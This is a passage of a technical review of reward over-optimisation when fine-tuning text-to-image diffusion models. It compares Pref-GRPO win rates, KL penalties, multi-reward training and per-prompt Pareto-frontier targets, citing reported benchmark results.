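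Random errors tend to cancel over many groups, but a consistent bias doesn't. When four images are equally good and differ only in brightness, a scorer with a slight bias towards dark images gives the darkest one an advantage of 1.34 if the four scores are evenly spaced, and up to 1.73 if the other three score the same, which is the most a truly better image could get. Later in training, the generator's images often become more alike, so biases like this can account for more of the remaining difference, while normalisation keeps the updates at full size.

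### Replacing scores with win rates

Pref-GRPO no longer scores images one at a time. A pairwise reward model looks at two images together and chooses the better one, and an image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf 1(x_i\succ x_j)$$

Here $G$ is the number of images in the group, and $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if $x_i$ wins and 0 otherwise. In Pref-GRPO, a narrow win therefore counts as much as a clear one. CaPO also uses win rates but calculates them from separate scores, so a narrow lead produces a win rate close to one half.

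Wang and colleagues give three reasons for the change. Win rates spread out between 0 and 1, while scores often cluster. Judging which of two similar images is better is easier than giving each an accurate score. Comparison is also how people judge similar images.

The first reason no longer holds after the next step of the method, which normalises the win rates just as GRPO normalises scores. If the comparisons put four images in a clear order, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. After normalisation, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as for scores of 3.50 to 3.53. A pairwise model with a slight but consistent bias towards dark images would also produce these advantages for four equally good images.

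Win rates do limit the influence of a single extreme score. In a group of 16 images where one gets a huge score and the other 15 are level, the top image's advantage under ordinary GRPO is 3.87. With win rates and a clear order among the images, the highest possible advantage is 1.63. An image that happens to exploit a serious error in the reward model therefore gets less than half the advantage, which should slow the spread of the exploit.

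The second reason could matter more. Two separate scores each contain an error, and a model given both images may detect a difference that separate scoring misses. However, comparing pairs requires more judgements, since 16 images form 120 pairs.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each image against one to five specific requirements. They report gains of 5.84% overall, 12.69% on text and 12.04% on logical reasoning, with no loss of visual quality and substantially less over-optimisation.

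This is the strongest case for the view that a coarse comparison can be safer than a fine score. But the pairwise reward model differs from HPS v2 and UnifiedReward, so the gains could come partly from its greater accuracy and not only from the change to win rates. Converting UnifiedReward's own scores into ranks would isolate the effect of coarseness. UniGenBench measures fidelity to the prompt, so the figures don't directly show whether the method reduces the dark and oversaturated styles that motivated it.

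Over-optimisation also occurs without GRPO's normalisation. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) train with one image per prompt, so there is no group to normalise. A second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from a partly denoised image, and updates favour steps that turn out better than predicted. Their generators still exploited the rewards. Ba and colleagues also saw exploitation when they passed the reward's gradient directly into the generator, a method that doesn't use advantages.

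Coarse rewards can also be exploited. Liang and colleagues found that exploitation was usually worse with rewards based on checkable facts than with human preference scores. A generator trained only on GenEval's checks of objects, numbers, colours and positions soon left out backgrounds and simplified scenes while still drawing the requested objects correctly. GenEval's scores have no fine differences that could be misleading, but GenEval doesn't check the background at all.

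### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty is the usual protection against over-optimisation. Liang and colleagues found that it slowed the growth of the reward, but that runs with and without it showed similar exploitation when they reached about the same reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton similarly found that, in language models, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The evidence for images is a visual comparison, with no published measure of how similar the exploitation was.

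The exact solution $p^*$ shows why the penalty can't separate exploits from improvements. If one kind of image scores higher than the rest by $a$, training multiplies its odds by $e^{a/\beta}$. For $a=10\beta$, that factor is about 22,000, and a style that began in one image in a thousand ends up in 96% of images. Doubling $\beta$ reduces the factor to about 148 and the final share to 13%. A strong penalty can therefore keep an exploit rare however long training lasts, but it holds back a real improvement with the same score advantage just as much.

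Shekhar and colleagues also consider a KL penalty insufficient, because the reference model's images aren't varied enough to begin with. Like the penalty, their entropy term depends on the images' probabilities and doesn't indicate which high scores are deserved.

### Training on several rewards

Additional rewards can supply some of the missing information if they measure what the first one ignores. When Liang and colleagues used HPS v2.1 alongside GenEval, the generator still drew the requested objects, and its scenes were richer and more natural. The generator could still come to rely on shortcuts if training ran long enough, so the team also recommends stopping early.

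They also trained on CLIP, HPS v2.1 and GenEval together, with equal weights. Each score in the second row of the table comes from a separate run that used only that reward.

| Training of SD 3.5 Medium | GenEval | HPS v2.1 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.228 |
| one reward per run | 0.976 | 0.364 | 0.303 |
| all three rewards together | 0.924 | 0.313 | 0.277 |

The combined run achieved 93% of the possible gain on GenEval, 73% on HPS v2.1 and 66% on CLIP. All three are training rewards, so the table shows how efficiently the method optimises them, not whether the images avoided exploits. As with the KL penalty, a combined run may look better at a given step partly because it has optimised each reward less. The fair comparison is between images from runs that have reached the same GenEval score.

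Combining rewards also helped partially in the Janus-Pro experiments. GPT-4o rated images as more realistic when the 7B model was trained on HPS and the detector together than on either alone. But many images were still oversaturated, and structural defects remained. HPS scores barely reflected these defects, and the detector usually gave both images in a pair the same score, so adding the two scores could do little to prevent them.

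### A separate target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to using one target for all prompts. They argue that some prompts allow much higher scores than others, so a target that suits one prompt can push the generator towards a higher score than any good image for another prompt could get. They write the usual loss as a constant minus the weighted sum of the rewards, and treat the constant as the target. But the constant has no effect on the gradient, so the usual loss has no target and pushes every reward upwards without limit.

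Their alternative gives the scores a target. Before training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo makes 50 images for each prompt, and four reward models score them. These scores determine the prompt's Pareto frontier, as in CaPO's choice of winners. During training, optimal transport matches the scores of new images to points on the frontier so that the total squared distance is as small as possible, and that distance is the loss. An image whose scores already lie on the frontier is therefore not pushed further, much as in a regression towards a quality gap.

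The four rewards were CLIP, HPS and two of the group's own models, ICT, which scores agreement with the prompt, and HP, which scores human preference. On two collections of human choices, CLIP matched the human choice 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP 88% each. The group had built one of these collections, which may favour its own models. It expected the less accurate rewards to be easier to exploit.

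Every 100 steps, GPT-4o inspected sample images for signs of collapse. At step 200 it found oversaturation and vertical stripes, which it attributed to HPS. The program removed HPS from training and returned to the version from step 100. At step 600 GPT-4o found pixelated textures, and the program removed CLIP and returned to the version from step 500. From step 800, with only ICT and HP left, the program replaced the fixed frontiers with the best images from the current batch.

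Detecting exploitation seems to require inspecting the images. Ba and colleagues also tried to detect it from the average rewards, their spread and their KL divergence from a reference distribution, but found no reliable pattern. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test images, and each inspection cost \$0.015.

The table shows how often the tuned model's image scored better or worse than the untuned model's on every reward listed, using PartiPrompts.

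| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| weighted sum of four rewards | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| fixed frontiers only | 34.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| fixed frontiers, with removal of failing rewards | 38.5% | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| full method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Using the frontiers alone produced more total failures than the weighted sum did, so prompt-specific targets don't explain the result by themselves. Removing HPS and CLIP helped, and so did the final stage. In the last column, the full method leads the weighted sum by three prompts (39 against 42). The largest improvement is on ICT and HP, the two rewards that stayed in training to the end. The tuned model had the higher CLIP score on only 43.6% of prompts, although the average CLIP score rose in another of the paper's tables. CLIP had been dropped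 before the end of training.

The human results are stronger. Ten annotators, judging fidelity to the prompt and visual appeal, chose the full method over the untuned generator 76.3% of the time and over the weighted sum 79.6% of the time. The published percentages all match whole numbers out of 93, so each comparison may have used far fewer than the study's 300 prompts, though the sampling error would still be only about 5 points. People evidently saw little benefit in the weighted sum, since it did no better against the full method than the untuned generator did. The closest rival was the model trained on HP alone, which lost 61.3% of the time, so a single accurate reward came nearer to the full method than four rewards of mixed quality did.
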